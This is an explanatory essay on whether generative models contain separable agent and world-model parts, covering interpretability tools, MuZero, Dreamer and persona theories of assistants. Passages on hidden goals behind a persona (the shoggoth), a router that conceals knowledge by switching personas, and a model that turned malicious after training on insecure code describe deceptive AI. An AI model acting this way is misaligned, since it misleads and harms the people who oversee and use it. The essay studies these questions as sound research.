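# Evidence that a generative model contains a separable agent and world model

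## What it means for a network to contain a separable agent and world model

A generative model is a neural network that has learned to predict the next element of a sequence. It can write new sequences by repeatedly predicting an element and adding it to the end. Language models do this with text. The same method works on records of behaviour, such as the moves and positions of a game, a robot's motor commands and the camera frames that followed them, or a transcript in which an assistant's words are the actions and user messages and tool outputs are the observations.

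A network that predicts such a record has to predict what the actor will do when the next element is an action, and how the world will respond when the next element is an observation. A policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action, given what has happened so far, and "agent" here means whatever implements that rule. A world model is whatever predicts the next observation or state, given what has happened so far and the action taken. One network can make both kinds of prediction, but making them well does not show that it uses two distinct components that somebody could find, damage or replace one at a time.

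Some systems have a separate agent and world model because their designers built them that way. The clearest example is Dreamer, a Google DeepMind system that learns to play video games. The version in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), by Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, has three neural networks: a world model that predicts the outcomes of possible actions, a critic that scores those outcomes, and an actor that picks the action. MuZero, DeepMind's program for board games and Atari, also has components with assigned roles. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues described three functions in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019): one turns the board or screen into a hidden state, another updates that state for a hypothetical move, and a third produces a policy and a forecast of the final result. They trained the three functions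 together and never required the hidden state to match the real state of the game, so it is debatable how independent MuZero's world model is of its policy.

Nobody designs a language model with separate components for the agent and the world model. Some robotics researchers have also dropped this separation. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) describes "world action models", in which a single generative process produces both the predicted video and the robot's actions. If networks like these contain a boundary between agent and world model, researchers have to discover it.

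### Why two sets of predictions are not two parts

Write $a_t$ for the action at time $t$, $o_t$ for the observation that follows it, and $h_t$ for everything that came before. The definition of conditional probability gives, for a single step,

$$P(a_t, o_t \mid h_t) = \pi(a_t \mid h_t)\; P(o_t \mid h_t, a_t).$$

By the chain rule, the probability of the whole record is the product of these factors over all steps. The factor $\pi$ has the form of a policy, and $P(o_t \mid h_t, a_t)$ has the form of a world model.

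If a record of actions and observations stops just before an action, a generative model of such records gives a distribution over that action. Once an action is appended, the model gives a distribution over the next observation. The chain rule allows any joint distribution to be factored this way, including one from a lookup table or an untrained network with random weights. So being able to read off both conditionals is no evidence that the network has separate parts for the agent and the world model.

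Take an agent in a slippery corridor. It steps right with probability 0.9 and left with probability 0.1, whatever square it is on. Any step succeeds with probability 0.8, and otherwise the agent slips and stays where it was. Four things can happen at each moment:

| | Step succeeds | Agent slips |
|---|---|---|
| Steps right | 0.72 | 0.18 |
| Steps left | 0.08 | 0.02 |

Network A stores 0.9 in one place and 0.8 in another, and multiplies them when it generates a sequence. Network B stores only the four numbers in the table. It gets the policy by adding the top row (0.72 + 0.18 = 0.9), and the chance that a rightward step succeeds by dividing (0.72 / 0.90 = 0.8). The two networks produce the same sequences with the same probabilities, and always make the same predictions about what comes next.

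If the floor gets worse and steps succeed only half the time, one number changes in Network A, from 0.8 to 0.5, while all four entries change in Network B, to 0.45, 0.45, 0.05 and 0.05. If the floor is restored but the agent now steps left as often as right, again only one number changes in Network A, while Network B's entries become 0.40, 0.10, 0.40 and 0.10.

*Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello et al., 2021) calls the general principle the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis. A small change in the world usually changes only a few terms of a description that follows the real causes, but many or all terms of one that does not. The paper's example is the altitude and temperature of weather stations. Austria and Switzerland have stations at different altitudes, but altitude affects temperature in much the same way in both countries. A model built as "altitude, then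 temperature given altitude" therefore needs only its altitude part changed when it is moved from one country to the other, while a model built as "temperature, then altitude given temperature" needs both parts changed. In the corridor, the floor and the agent's habit are independent of each other, but Network B fits the corridor perfectly without reproducing that independence internally.

Behaviour also doesn't determine the order of computation. A network could draw the next position first, with probability 0.72 for one square right, 0.20 for no change and 0.08 for one square left. It could then choose the action "right" always if the position moved right, with probability 0.9 if it did not move, and never if it moved left. The chance of choosing "right" is 0.72 + (0.20 × 0.9) = 0.90, as before. Yu (2026) proves the general result in *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy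 Learning and Imitated World-Action Models*. For any controller that imagines a future and then infers an action to go with it, there is a controller that picks actions directly and behaves identically in every environment.

### Four claims of increasing strength

"This network contains an agent and a world model" can therefore mean quite different things:

1. The outputs factor. The network's probabilities split into a policy term and an observation term.
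2. A world model is recoverable. Somebody could compute, from the network or its behaviour, what the world will do after an action, whether or not a distinct part holds that information.
3. Each function has a separate mechanism. Some neurons, weights or directions in the network's activity carry the predictions about the world and not the choice of action, and others carry the choice and not the predictions.
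4. Each function is separately modifiable. Somebody could change or replace either one while the other carries on as before.

The claim that the outputs factor is true of every model of action-observation sequences. Recoverability is a stronger claim, because it requires the recovered predictions to be correct about some world. Networks A and B meet this requirement, but the network with random weights does not.

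One limit on recoverability is that division fails for actions the agent never takes. Suppose the agent only steps right. Both left-hand entries in Network B are then zero, so the chance that a leftward step succeeds becomes zero divided by zero, which is undefined. Yu therefore restricts the recovery by division to actions with positive probability. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues, 2026) similarly uses a special symbol to mark any question about an action outside the agent's repertoire.

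In one of their examples, a hidden switch has two positions. One action resets the switch by the toss of a fair coin, another holds it still, and each observation is a noisy reading of its position. An agent could hold the switch indefinitely and keep accumulating readings, so a full model of the environment needs infinitely many internal states to track every possible degree of confidence about the position. The agent in the example never holds the switch more than twice before resetting it, so a model of the agent and the switch together needs only five states. A network trained only on this agent's records doesn't need to learn the rest, and a world model recovered from it may cover only the small part of the world that the agent visits.

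The other limit is causal. Suppose the corridor floor is wet half the time, and steps succeed with probability 1 on a dry floor and 0.6 on a wet one, which still averages 0.8. The person whose steps fill the training record can see the puddles, which are missing from the record, and steps left only when the floor is dry. Every leftward step in the record therefore succeeds, and a network that fits the record perfectly will give a leftward step a success probability of 1. But if somebody pushed the agent left at random moments, the step would succeed with probability 0.8. Yu lists the assumptions needed to rule such cases out, chiefly that nothing missing from the history influences both the action and its outcome. Records of human behaviour will often break that assumption, since people usually know things they do not write down.

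The claim about separate mechanisms holds for Network A, which has one place for the habit and another for the floor. It fails for Network B when judged entry by entry, because each of that network's four numbers mixes the habit and the floor.

The idea of separate modifiability comes from psychology. Sternberg (2001), in *Separate modifiability, mental modules, and the use of pure and composite measures*, defined two parts of a mental process as modules if and only if each can be changed without changing the other. His evidence for modularity is a pair of manipulations, each of which changes a different part and leaves the other alone. He adds that this invariance has to be general. For example, changing the floor should leave the agent's habit alone whether the habit is 0.9, 0.5 or 0.2.

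A network can have distinct parts and still fail this test. Suppose a cautious version of Network A has a stepping rule that depends on the stored floor number, giving "right" a probability of 0.9 on a good floor but only 0.5 on a bad one. The stepping rule is still a separate part, and an engineer could rewrite it without changing any predictions about slipping. But rewriting the floor number would change the steps as well as the predictions. Any agent that plans will have some of this asymmetry, because planning means using predictions to choose actions.

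Dreamer 4 is a real example of a network with a separable agent and world model. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes how it combines the two in one transformer, the architecture behind most language models, in which each position gathers information from other positions by "attention". The engineers built in a separation that runs mostly in one direction. The positions that represent the agent can attend to all the others, but no other position can attend to them. The agent's current task can therefore influence the predicted video only through the agent's actions. In the last phase of training, the team froze the transformer and updated only the small output networks for the policy and for estimating future reward, so the policy improved while the predictions stayed exactly the same. Training the whole transformer in this phase gave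 a small gain, but the team then had to keep training it on prediction as well to preserve that function.

### What counts as a world model inside a network

The term "world model" has a second common use that matters for interpreting the experiments. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) wanted a definition that an experimenter could check. They say a network has a world model when, roughly, its internal state mirrors a simplified version of the process that generated its data.

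Their illustration is a robot vacuum cleaner. The world $W$ is a real living room. A camera turns it into input $X$, by a function $\alpha$. The first half of the network, $f_1$, turns the input into internal activations $Z$, and the second half, $f_2$, turns the activations into motor commands $Y$. The candidate world model $M$ is the robot's place on a floor plan. There are now two ways to get from the room to the floor plan. Somebody could draw the robot on the plan directly, which is a function $\varphi_1$ from $W$ to $M$. Or they could let the camera take its picture, run the first half of the network, and read the robot's place off the activations with a function $g$. The activations contain a world model if both routes arrive at the same answer:

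$$\varphi_1 = g \circ f_1 \circ \alpha.$$

Both $\varphi_1$ and $g$ must come from a class of simple functions fixed in advance, and $g$ is usually linear. Without this restriction the definition would be trivial to satisfy, since a complicated enough $g$ could itself perform the computation attributed to the network.

A network can still meet the definition for trivial reasons, so Li and colleagues add conditions to exclude them. A world model is *learned* if no equally simple function could read it directly off the input. If the corridor record lists every square the agent stood on, the input already contains the agent's position, so finding it in the activations doesn't show that the network learned it. If the record lists only the direction of each step and whether it succeeded, the network has to combine the two and keep a running total, which a linear function of the input can't do.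 A world model is *emergent* if no simple function could read it off the output either. A network whose task is to report the agent's position will represent that position somewhere, because the task more or less requires it.

The remaining conditions concern how the network uses its world model. A world model is *causal* if its value determines some aspect of the output that varies from case to case. Li and colleagues give the example of a 2017 experiment on a network that predicted the next character of Amazon reviews, in which a single neuron tracked whether a review was favourable. The network wrote negative continuations when the experimenters held that neuron at zero and positive ones when they held it at one. A world model is *causally complete* if its value determines the whole output. The sentiment neuron doesn't meet this condition, since knowing whether a review is favourable rarely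 determines its next character. Li and colleagues think completeness is achievable for small artificial tasks such as modular arithmetic, but unlikely ever to be found in ChatGPT.

The corridor shows why the causal condition is needed. The agent's chances of stepping right and of slipping are the same on every square, so a network could track the agent's position perfectly, in a form that counts as learned and emergent, without the position ever affecting its predictions. If the corridor had a wall at each end, the position would matter for prediction.

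This definition requires more than accurate prediction. Li and colleagues point out that a lookup table could predict every position in tic-tac-toe, but that calling it a model of the game would be unhelpful. The definition is less demanding in another respect, because it covers only the state of the world and leaves the effects of actions to future work. Roboticists tend to insist on including those effects. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) reserves the term for predictive models of how a robot and its surroundings change under the robot's actions, which excludes systems that merely generate plausible video. A network could meet either definition without meeting the other. Network A predicts slips but has no map of the corridor, while another network might have an excellent map and nothing that predicts a slip.

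The definition also does not mention a policy. A network could use the same internal floor plan both to choose the next step and to predict its result. A network that meets all the conditions has a recoverable representation of the world that affects its output, but it may or may not have separate mechanisms for choosing and predicting.

### Tools for looking inside

Experimenters have a few techniques for investigating that question. We can illustrate what each can detect with hypothetical versions of Networks A and B that handle many different corridors and compute their stored numbers anew for each one. The numbers are then activations, the temporary values inside a network as it processes an input.

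A probe is a small classifier trained to read some quantity from a network's activations. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026) classify probes among the methods that observe a network without altering it, and say that such methods generate hypotheses about what drives its behaviour. A successful probe does not show that the network stores the quantity separately, because the probe may be computing it from other values. In Network B, the two entries in the top row always add up to the agent's chance of stepping right, and the two entries in the "succeeds" column always add up to the quality of the floor. A linear probe can add these entries, so it would recover both quantities without error even though no entry is devoted to either.

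Ablation, or lesioning, means removing or silencing part of a network to see which abilities suffer. The experimenter may set an activation to zero, to its average over many inputs, or to its value on an unrelated input. In Network A, setting the floor number to zero makes the network predict that every step will fail, while the agent still steps right nine times in ten. In Network B, the experimenter can set the entry for successful leftward steps to zero and rescale the other three to add up to one. The network then predicts that leftward steps always fail, but the chance of stepping right also rises from 0.90 to about 0.98, so one lesion disturbs both functions. Inferring separate parts from selective damage is harder than predicting selective damage from separate parts, and neuropsychologists have long argued over that inference under the name of double dissociation.

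An edit replaces an internal representation with another value to see how the output changes. The new value often comes from a run on a different input, in which case the technique is called activation patching, though Cirillo and colleagues count it as a kind of ablation. They demonstrate it on a network that identifies sounds from pictures of their frequencies. They saved the activation of one early module while the network processed the sound of a vacuum cleaner, and inserted it while the network processed the sound of rain. The score for "vacuum cleaner" rose from 0.002 to 7.753 and the network changed its answer. The same operation on Network A would copy the floor number from an icy corridor into a dry one, and the test of separateness would be whether the agent's steps stayed the same.

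These methods assume that the experimenter knows which parts of the network to probe, silence or overwrite, and single neurons are often the wrong parts. A network can represent more concepts than it has neurons by letting their representations overlap, so that one neuron responds to several unrelated things. Many researchers therefore work with subspaces, which are sets of directions in a network's activations. Moving along one of these directions may change many neurons at once in fixed proportions. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) notes that many forms of patching can be understood in the same way if subspaces, not neurons, are treated as the basic units.

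Subspaces also complicate the verdict on Network B. Suppose it stores the logarithms of its four entries, which is closer to what language models compute. Subtracting log 2 from both "succeeds" entries, adding log 2 to both "slips" entries, and rescaling so that the probabilities add up to one makes the floor more slippery. The probabilities become 0.45, 0.45, 0.05 and 0.05, and the policy stays at exactly 0.9. The same change would preserve any other policy too. A direction in the space of log probabilities therefore represents the floor's slipperiness, even though no single entry does. But this relies on the floor being equally slippery for leftward and rightward steps. If leftward steps had succeeded only half the time to begin with, the same change would have lowered the chance of stepping right from 0.90 to about 0.85.

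## Three views of how agent and simulator are arranged

If a network contains both an agent and a simulator, they could be arranged in several ways. On the planner view, an agent holds a simulation of the world and consults it before acting. On the simulator view, the simulator comes first and produces agents because agents occur in what it models, as a traffic simulation must include drivers. On the mixed view, training has blended the two so thoroughly that no boundary exists. The views differ over what should happen when someone alters one of the two functions, so experiments can in principle decide between them.

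### The planner view

Reinforcement learning trains a network by rewarding actions that turn out well. In the "model-based" kind, the network also learns to predict how actions will turn out. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two uses for those predictions. An agent can use them to choose its next action, or it can learn from imaginary experience that the model generates. MuZero uses its model before every move, while Dreamer's actor learns entirely from imaginary experience.

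Schrittwieser and colleagues write MuZero's three learned functions as

$$s^0 = h(o_1,\dots,o_t), \qquad (r^k, s^k) = g(s^{k-1}, a^k), \qquad (p^k, v^k) = f(s^k).$$

Here $h$ produces the hidden state, $g$ updates it for an imagined action and predicts the reward, and $f$ gives suggested probabilities for each action, $p$, and a forecast of future reward, $v$. MuZero uses these functions to grow a tree of imagined futures. At each point in the tree it follows the action with the highest score:

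$$Q(s,a) + c\; p(a \mid s)\, \frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1 + N(s,a)}.$$

Here $Q$ is the average value the search has found after that action, $N$ is the number of times the search has tried it, and $c$ sets the balance between the two terms. The first term favours actions that have led to high values, and the second favours actions that the policy rates as probable and the search has not yet tried much. The more often the search has tried an action, the more likely MuZero is to take it in the real game.

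This arrangement is attractive because an agent with a good model can work out what to do in situations where it has never acted. He and colleagues point out that with a perfect model and unlimited planning time, an agent "can act optimally by exhaustively searching with the model", and needs no real experience. It could also take on a new goal without relearning the world. If the prize moved from the right end of the corridor to the left, the agent would need a new destination but could keep its model of the corridor. There is also a theorem that the behaviour of a sufficiently capable agent determines a world model.

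Much early theory about AI agents assumed this arrangement, with a decision procedure that could be detached from one world model and attached to another. Philosophers describe people similarly in the belief-desire-intention model, which *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) takes from Michael Bratman. In this model, an agent has beliefs about the current state of the world and desires that rank possible future states, and it forms intentions from both. Andreas suggests identifying a system's beliefs as the components that carry a lot of information about the agent's past observations, and its desires as those that are independent of these observations but carry a lot of information about the agent's actions. A network's components need not fit either description.

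### The simulator view

Andreas uses the same model of people to argue for a different picture of language models. People with beliefs $B$ and desires $D$ form an intention $I$ to communicate something, and then produce an utterance $U$:

$$(B, D) \sim p_{\text{agent}}, \qquad I \sim p_{\text{intention}}(\cdot \mid B, D), \qquad U \sim p_{\text{utterance}}(\cdot \mid I).$$

A language model trains only on text, but it can predict that text better if it infers something about the writer. Suppose a text begins, "The best evidence that rutabagas are sentient is that". To continue it plausibly, a model has to estimate what else someone with that belief would think. Andreas claims that language models sometimes form partial representations of a writer's beliefs, desires and intentions, and that these representations influence the text the models produce.

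To demonstrate this with a small example, Andreas invented an encyclopedia with three types of author. Type A authors believe one set of propositions, type B authors believe another, and type O authors believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each article listed ten propositions from one author without stating the author's type. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 articles and had it write new ones. About 31% were consistent with a type A author and 33% with a type B author, and the other 36% could only have come from type O. A linear probe on the network's activations at the fifth word or symbol identified the author's type with 98% accuracy. When Andreas started the network from the average activations for type A articles, it produced type A text 89% of the time.

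Andreas asks whether this network as a whole is an agent with something to communicate, and answers "Clearly not", because its apparent beliefs change from one article to the next. It can imitate an agent once something specifies which one. The experiment is less informative about whether the world model is separate, because the articles contain only what their authors believe. Without an independent record of which propositions are true, the network could not learn about a world apart from those beliefs.

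Another of Andreas's examples, from a version of GPT-3, does separate a character's beliefs from the facts of the world. The prompt described Pat, a physicist, watching someone drop a bowling ball and a leaf in a vacuum chamber. The model wrote that Pat expected them to fall at the same rate. When Andreas changed the prompt so that Pat had never seen the demonstration, the model wrote that Pat expected the bowling ball to land first, then added that this was incorrect.

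Andreas also discusses an experiment in which Lin, Hilton and Evans asked language models questions that people online usually get wrong. With an ordinary prompt, about 38% of the answers were truthful. The figure rose to 58% when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith", and fell below 20% when the prompt contained conspiracy theories. None of the prompts revealed any answers, so the difference came from the kind of author the model was imitating. On the simulator view, the network had the facts in every case, but only some of its characters used them. But Professor Smith still got 42% of the questions wrong, and the experiment does not show whether the network lacked those facts or the prompt failed to bring them out.

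In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) of Anthropic apply this idea to current AI assistants. They credit it to several earlier writers, including Andreas and the online author janus. In their account, a base model learns to simulate many personas, or characters based on the real people, fictional people and AI systems in its training text. Post-training then refines one persona, "the Assistant", and users mostly interact with that character.

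Marks and colleagues call the purest version of this the operating system view. On this view, the language model, even after post-training, is "not too different" from a predictive model with no goals. It runs the Assistant as a simulation engine might run a simulated person, without using the Assistant for purposes of its own. They suggest imagining "persona submodules" inside the network that produce all goal-directed behaviour. Post-training may rewire these submodules or add something simple, such as a filter that blocks sexual content, but it doesn't create another agent.

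Chess illustrates the difference between the simulator and planner views. A network that imitates grandmasters and a network trained to win will both play strong, purposeful moves. But in a position where grandmasters usually blunder, a good imitator should blunder too, because it copies players who are trying to win and isn't trying to win itself.

### Shoggoths and routers

Other people suspect that an assistant's persona hides something with goals of its own. They picture the language model as a shoggoth, a tentacled monster from H. P. Lovecraft's fiction, wearing a friendly mask. Marks and colleagues compare this to an actor playing Hamlet, who could have the prince call for higher pay for actors. Unlike the actor, the shoggoth need not have a human psychology, and it might drop the mask altogether in unfamiliar circumstances. This is the planner view applied to a language model, with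 an agent in charge that uses its ability to simulate people as one of its tools.

Marks and colleagues report that a post-trained model mostly behaves like a base model outside its usual dialogue format, which counts against strong versions of this view. When they gave Claude Opus 4.6 the bare text "Please write me a poem about cats", it continued as though the sentence were part of a computer file, adding brackets and software settings. If the network had its own goals, we might expect some sign of them when the Assistant was absent. But an agent with goals might have no reason to pursue them by completing a line about cats, and Marks and colleagues do not think such observations settle much.

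In the router view, the network has much less agency. Post-training creates a simple mechanism that chooses which persona to run, and the personas do everything else. For instance, if developers reward a model for keeping users engaged, this mechanism could learn to switch personas until one holds the user's interest. The whole system would then pursue engagement even if none of its personas cared about it.

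A system like this could also deceive people without containing a dishonest character. Marks and colleagues imagine a model with two personas, Alice, who has knowledge up to 2025, and Bob, who has knowledge only up to 2020. Its developers train it to be well informed but to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. The model might learn a version of Alice who lies, or it might switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Bob would be truthful when he said he didn't know about them, but the system would still be hiding what it can say as Alice.

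Marks and colleagues expect a router to be crude compared with its personas. Its "goal" would probably be something its training obviously rewarded, and its behaviour at any moment would still look like some persona's. On our map it belongs close to the simulator view, differing only in that it adds a separate mechanism that influences action. Finding that mechanism would not give us the whole agent, because the skills and plans would still be in the personas.

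They also consider a hidden agent that is itself a persona. A network might simulate an actor who plays the Assistant, and the actor's own aims might affect the performance. An experimenter who found goals behind the Assistant would therefore still have to determine whether those goals belonged to the network or to another character.

### Does post-training reuse personas or build a new agent?

Which of these views is right depends partly on what post-training does to a base model. One argument for reuse is that post-training mostly brings out abilities the model already has. Base models have seen plenty of good and bad code, and often write bad code because it is the likelier continuation. Training them to write good code may mainly change which kind they produce. Marks and colleagues cite mixed evidence for this argument. Guo and colleagues found that language models struggle to learn encryption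 schemes that are rare in their original training data, but Donoway and colleagues found that small models seemed to learn to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch.

A strict form of this argument treats post-training as updating on evidence about the Assistant's character. If $c$ is a possible character and the training example is a response $y$ to a prompt $x$, then

$$P(c \mid x, y) \propto P(y \mid x, c)\, P(c \mid x).$$

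Suppose a base model gives a 99% probability to a careful Assistant and 1% to a malicious one. The careful Assistant puts a security hole in a user's code 1% of the time, and the malicious one does so half the time. One example of insecure code raises the probability of the malicious Assistant from 1% to about 34%, and a second independent example raises it to about 96%. If the user had asked for insecure code as an exercise, both Assistants would be equally likely to supply it, and the probabilities would not change.

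The numbers are invented, but real models show the same pattern. Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code, and in unrelated conversations it began to say it wanted to harm people. Other researchers found that this spread of bad behaviour disappeared when the training prompts explicitly requested insecure code. Marks and colleagues take these results as support for the persona account, since a person who sabotages code unasked is more likely to be malicious in general. They still consider the strict Bayesian version somewhat too strong, because post-trained models contain some features that base models lack.

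Marks and colleagues also argue that reusing personas is easy because a base model can already simulate people with many kinds of goals in many circumstances. Post-training consists almost entirely of conversations in which an assistant behaves as a helpful, knowledgeable person might. Adjusting an existing persona is a much smaller change than building a new agent, and they think deep learning probably favours smaller changes. They compare this to evolution, which adapted the same forelimb bones for different purposes in different vertebrates instead of producing new bones from scratch.

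Neither argument rules out a new agent. Networks that start with random weights have learned superhuman chess, shogi and Go through reinforcement learning, without any human games to imitate. They have no personas to reuse, so reinforcement learning can evidently build agency without them. As developers apply more reinforcement learning to a language model, there is more opportunity for a new agent to form, and that agent need not resemble the base model as closely. Marks and colleagues think this would be most likely in jobs that no human character could do, such as running hundreds of factories at once or interpreting raw data from industrial sensors.

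Developers greatly expanded post-training during 2025, but Marks and colleagues did not have the impression that the persona account became less useful for predicting what assistants do. This informal judgement is about behaviour, so a new agent that had learned to act like the Assistant could leave the same impression.

### The mixed view

The planner and simulator views both assume that a model's agent and world model are separable. Andreas acknowledges that this may be wrong. A highly structured agent may have particular components for its beliefs and desires, but in a single undivided network "these pieces may be harder to disentangle". In the strongest version of the mixed view, a language model has no separate decision process that someone could extract and connect to a different world model.

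Training does little to directly favor keeping the functions apart, because a network's score depends on its outputs, and Networks A and B have identical outputs. It may indirectly favor Network A when floors and habits vary independently across many corridors, because storing two numbers takes less capacity than storing four. But training also favors sharing. If the corridor has a wall at each end, a network must detect the wall both to predict that a step into it will fail and to avoid taking that step. One wall detector can serve both purposes. Removing it would then damage both abilities, and adjusting it to improve the agent's choices could spoil the predictions. The Dreamer 4 team included extra training on prediction to guard against this kind of damage.

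Training for reward also tends to preserve only the facts that matter for reward. The theory of value equivalence makes this precise. Let $P$ and $r$ be the real transition probabilities and rewards, and let $\tilde P$ and $\tilde r$ be the model's. The model is value-equivalent to the world, for a set of policies $\Pi$ and a set of value functions $\mathcal V$, if for every $\pi$ in $\Pi$, every $v$ in $\mathcal V$ and every starting state,

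$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi,\, s' \sim \tilde P}\big[\tilde r + \gamma v(s')\big] = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi,\, s' \sim P}\big[r + \gamma v(s')\big],$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. The model has to get the average value right, but it doesn't have to get the next state right.

In a simple example, a door always leads to a room worth 5 points, but a model predicts that it leads half the time to a room worth nothing and half the time to a room worth 10. The average is 5, so the model values the door correctly while being wrong about the room every time. If the agent's preferences then change so that the 10-point room is worth 20, the model's value for the door rises to 10, but the real value is still 5. The error was already in the world model, but it didn't affect the door's value under the old preferences.

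The choice of goals therefore affects which facts a network needs to learn, even if the network stores the facts and the goals separately. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that the set of adequate models shrinks as the policies and value functions become more varied, until only the true dynamics remain. An agent with many different goals can tolerate less of this kind of error than one with a single fixed goal.

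### Does MuZero's world model work for other agents?

MuZero is a useful test of these ideas because it has a separate function for predicting the world. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) emphasises that its designers trained this function to predict what matters for planning: rewards, values and improved policies. He et al. tested whether the learned model stayed accurate for policies other than MuZero's own.

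They trained 30 MuZero agents to balance a pole on a cart, 30 to land a simulated spacecraft and 20 to play the Atari game Breakout, and saved copies at various stages of training. Their measure of accuracy was fairly lenient. For a given sequence of actions, they compared the total reward the model predicted with the total the real game would deliver:

$$\left|\;\sum_{k=0}^{n-1} \gamma^k r_{t+k} \;-\; \sum_{k=0}^{n-1} \gamma^k \hat r_{t+k}\;\right|,$$

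where $\hat r$ is a predicted reward and $n$ is the number of actions. A model could do well on this test while getting everything else about the game wrong.

The model's predictions for MuZero's current policy were almost perfect over short sequences and got worse over longer ones. The team then tried every possible sequence of a fixed length, eight actions for the pole and four for the other games. In all three games, the model's error was larger for sequences that MuZero was less likely to choose. The team also used the model from one stage of training to evaluate the same agent's policy from another. Each model was most accurate for the policy of its own stage, and early models made large errors on later policies in the pole and spacecraft tasks. This was less evident in Breakout, perhaps because the team looked only five steps ahead there.

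The model's errors hurt planning. He and colleagues removed the policy's suggestions from the search, so that it explored all actions equally. They also replaced the learned value forecasts with random play inside the model, to isolate the model's contribution. In the pole task, the search had some success but did much worse than the same search using the game's real rules. In the other two games it failed completely. With the policy's suggestions restored, the search stayed mostly among actions for which the model was accurate, so MuZero's policy helps the planner avoid the model's errors as well as saving time.

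So this "world model" was a distinct component with a distinct job, but it did not stay accurate for other agents. That doesn't prove that the agent and the world model were mixed, because a perfectly separate world model would have the same weakness if it had learned only from one agent's narrow experience, such as that of the agent that never held the hidden switch more than twice. He and colleagues did not try to distinguish these explanations, and they caution that their findings may not apply to systems with other training objectives. For instance, EfficientZero, a later version of MuZero, also learns to make its predicted hidden state match the one it computes from the next real observation, according to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024).

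*Demystifying MuZero Planning* (Guei, Ju and colleagues, 2024) helps explain how MuZero plays so well with a flawed model. The researchers trained versions of MuZero with an extra network that reconstructs the board or screen from the hidden state. The reconstructions were worse for unfamiliar positions from early in training, which fits the earlier results. In Go and the five-in-a-row game Gomoku, predictions stayed broadly accurate over long sequences. In three Atari games, they drifted badly after about five steps, which is as far ahead as MuZero is trained to predict. The planner could tolerate many of these errors because it averages over many predicted positions, and in Go overestimates and underestimates partly cancelled out. But scores in Breakout and Ms. Pacman fell when the search ran to thousands of simulations per move.

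In Gomoku, the search sometimes continued after the game was over or put a stone on an occupied point. The redrawn boards became blurry in these impossible positions, but the model's prediction of the winner stayed accurate for about ten moves past the end. This is roughly what we would expect from value equivalence. However, Guei and colleagues trained the hidden states and the redrawing network together, which encouraged the hidden states to represent the game visually. Ordinary MuZero isn't trained this way, so its hidden states may keep less of this information.

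### What each view predicts

On any of these views, changing a fact may also change actions, so what stays the same is more informative. On the planner view, a new goal should not change the predicted consequences of each action. On the simulator view, changing a fact may not change what a simulated character does, because the character acts on its beliefs. If somebody edits the network so that a bridge is out, a character who hasn't heard should still drive towards it.

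Removing "the agent" also means different things on different views. On the simulator view, an experimenter could remove the Assistant and leave the simulation of everyone else intact. Removing the ability to simulate any agent would damage the world model too, because much of the world consists of people doing things. On the shoggoth view, the Assistant and the agent behind it are separate targets for removal.

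Marks and colleagues allow for "persona leakage", in which the Assistant's traits affect text that is not in its voice. They offer it as one explanation for why Claude's preferences apparently influenced its prediction of a coin flip. With enough leakage, the operating system view becomes hard to distinguish from the mixed view, so defenders of the operating system view would need to say in advance how much leakage they expect and where. The table gives each view's predictions assuming no leakage.

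| View | Somebody changes preferences | Somebody changes facts about the world | Somebody removes the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner: an agent uses a simulation | Choices change; predicted consequences of each action stay the same | Predictions change, and plans change where the fact matters; goals stay the same | The network can still predict the results of actions that somebody else supplies |
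| Shoggoth: the network has goals behind the persona | Changing the Assistant's preferences leaves the hidden goals intact, and they may reappear in unfamiliar situations | The hidden agent changes its plans, including how it uses the Assistant | Removing the Assistant leaves the hidden goals; removing the hidden agent leaves a simulator of personas |
| Simulator, or operating system: a simulator produces agents | The edited character acts differently; other characters and the rest of the world stay the same | Events change for everyone, but characters who do not know the fact act as before | Removing one character leaves the others and the world intact; removing all agents damages predictions about people |
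| Router: a simple mechanism chooses among personas | Changing one persona leaves the selection rule intact, and the rule may switch to another persona | Personas respond as simulated characters would; the selection rule changes only if the fact is one of its cues | Removing the router leaves capable personas but ends the steering among them |
| Mixed: no boundary exists | Predictions change along with choices, even for actions and events that the preferences do not concern | Goals and skills change along with predictions, in ways the fact does not explain | Any removal that stops goal-directed action also damages prediction |

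## The case for inferring separate parts from double dissociations

A lesion experiment can show what else a network loses when it loses its agent, but researchers still have to interpret the result. People who study brain injuries have the same problem. *Quantifying Dissociations in Neuropsychological Research* (Bates, Appelbaum and colleagues, 2003) traces their usual solution to the physician Bouillaud, who wrote in 1825 that two activities are functionally separate if an injury can disrupt either one without the other. In a single dissociation, damage impairs one task and spares another. A double dissociation adds a second case, in which damage spares the first task and impairs the second.

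### Teuber's argument

The psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber set out the modern version of this argument in 1955, while discussing what the temporal lobes do. Damage to both lobes makes it harder to tell things apart by sight. Davies (2010) points out in *Double Dissociation* that the finding leaves open whether other brain areas also contribute to this ability and whether the temporal lobes also do other things.

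Teuber took both possibilities seriously because of Karl Lashley's work on rats. Lashley reported in 1930 that rats lost the habit of telling bright from dim only after injury to the area striata. But they lost the habit of running a maze after destruction of that area or any other of the same size. So one ability can depend on a small region while another depends on the whole cortex, including that region.

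Another of Lashley's findings was a bigger problem for mapping the brain by damaging it. Rats had serious trouble with a complex maze if they had lost more than 15% of the cortex, wherever the damage was, but they could still run a simpler maze after losing as much as half. Rats probably use the same tissue for both mazes and need less of it for the simple one, rather than having a separate part of the brain for each.

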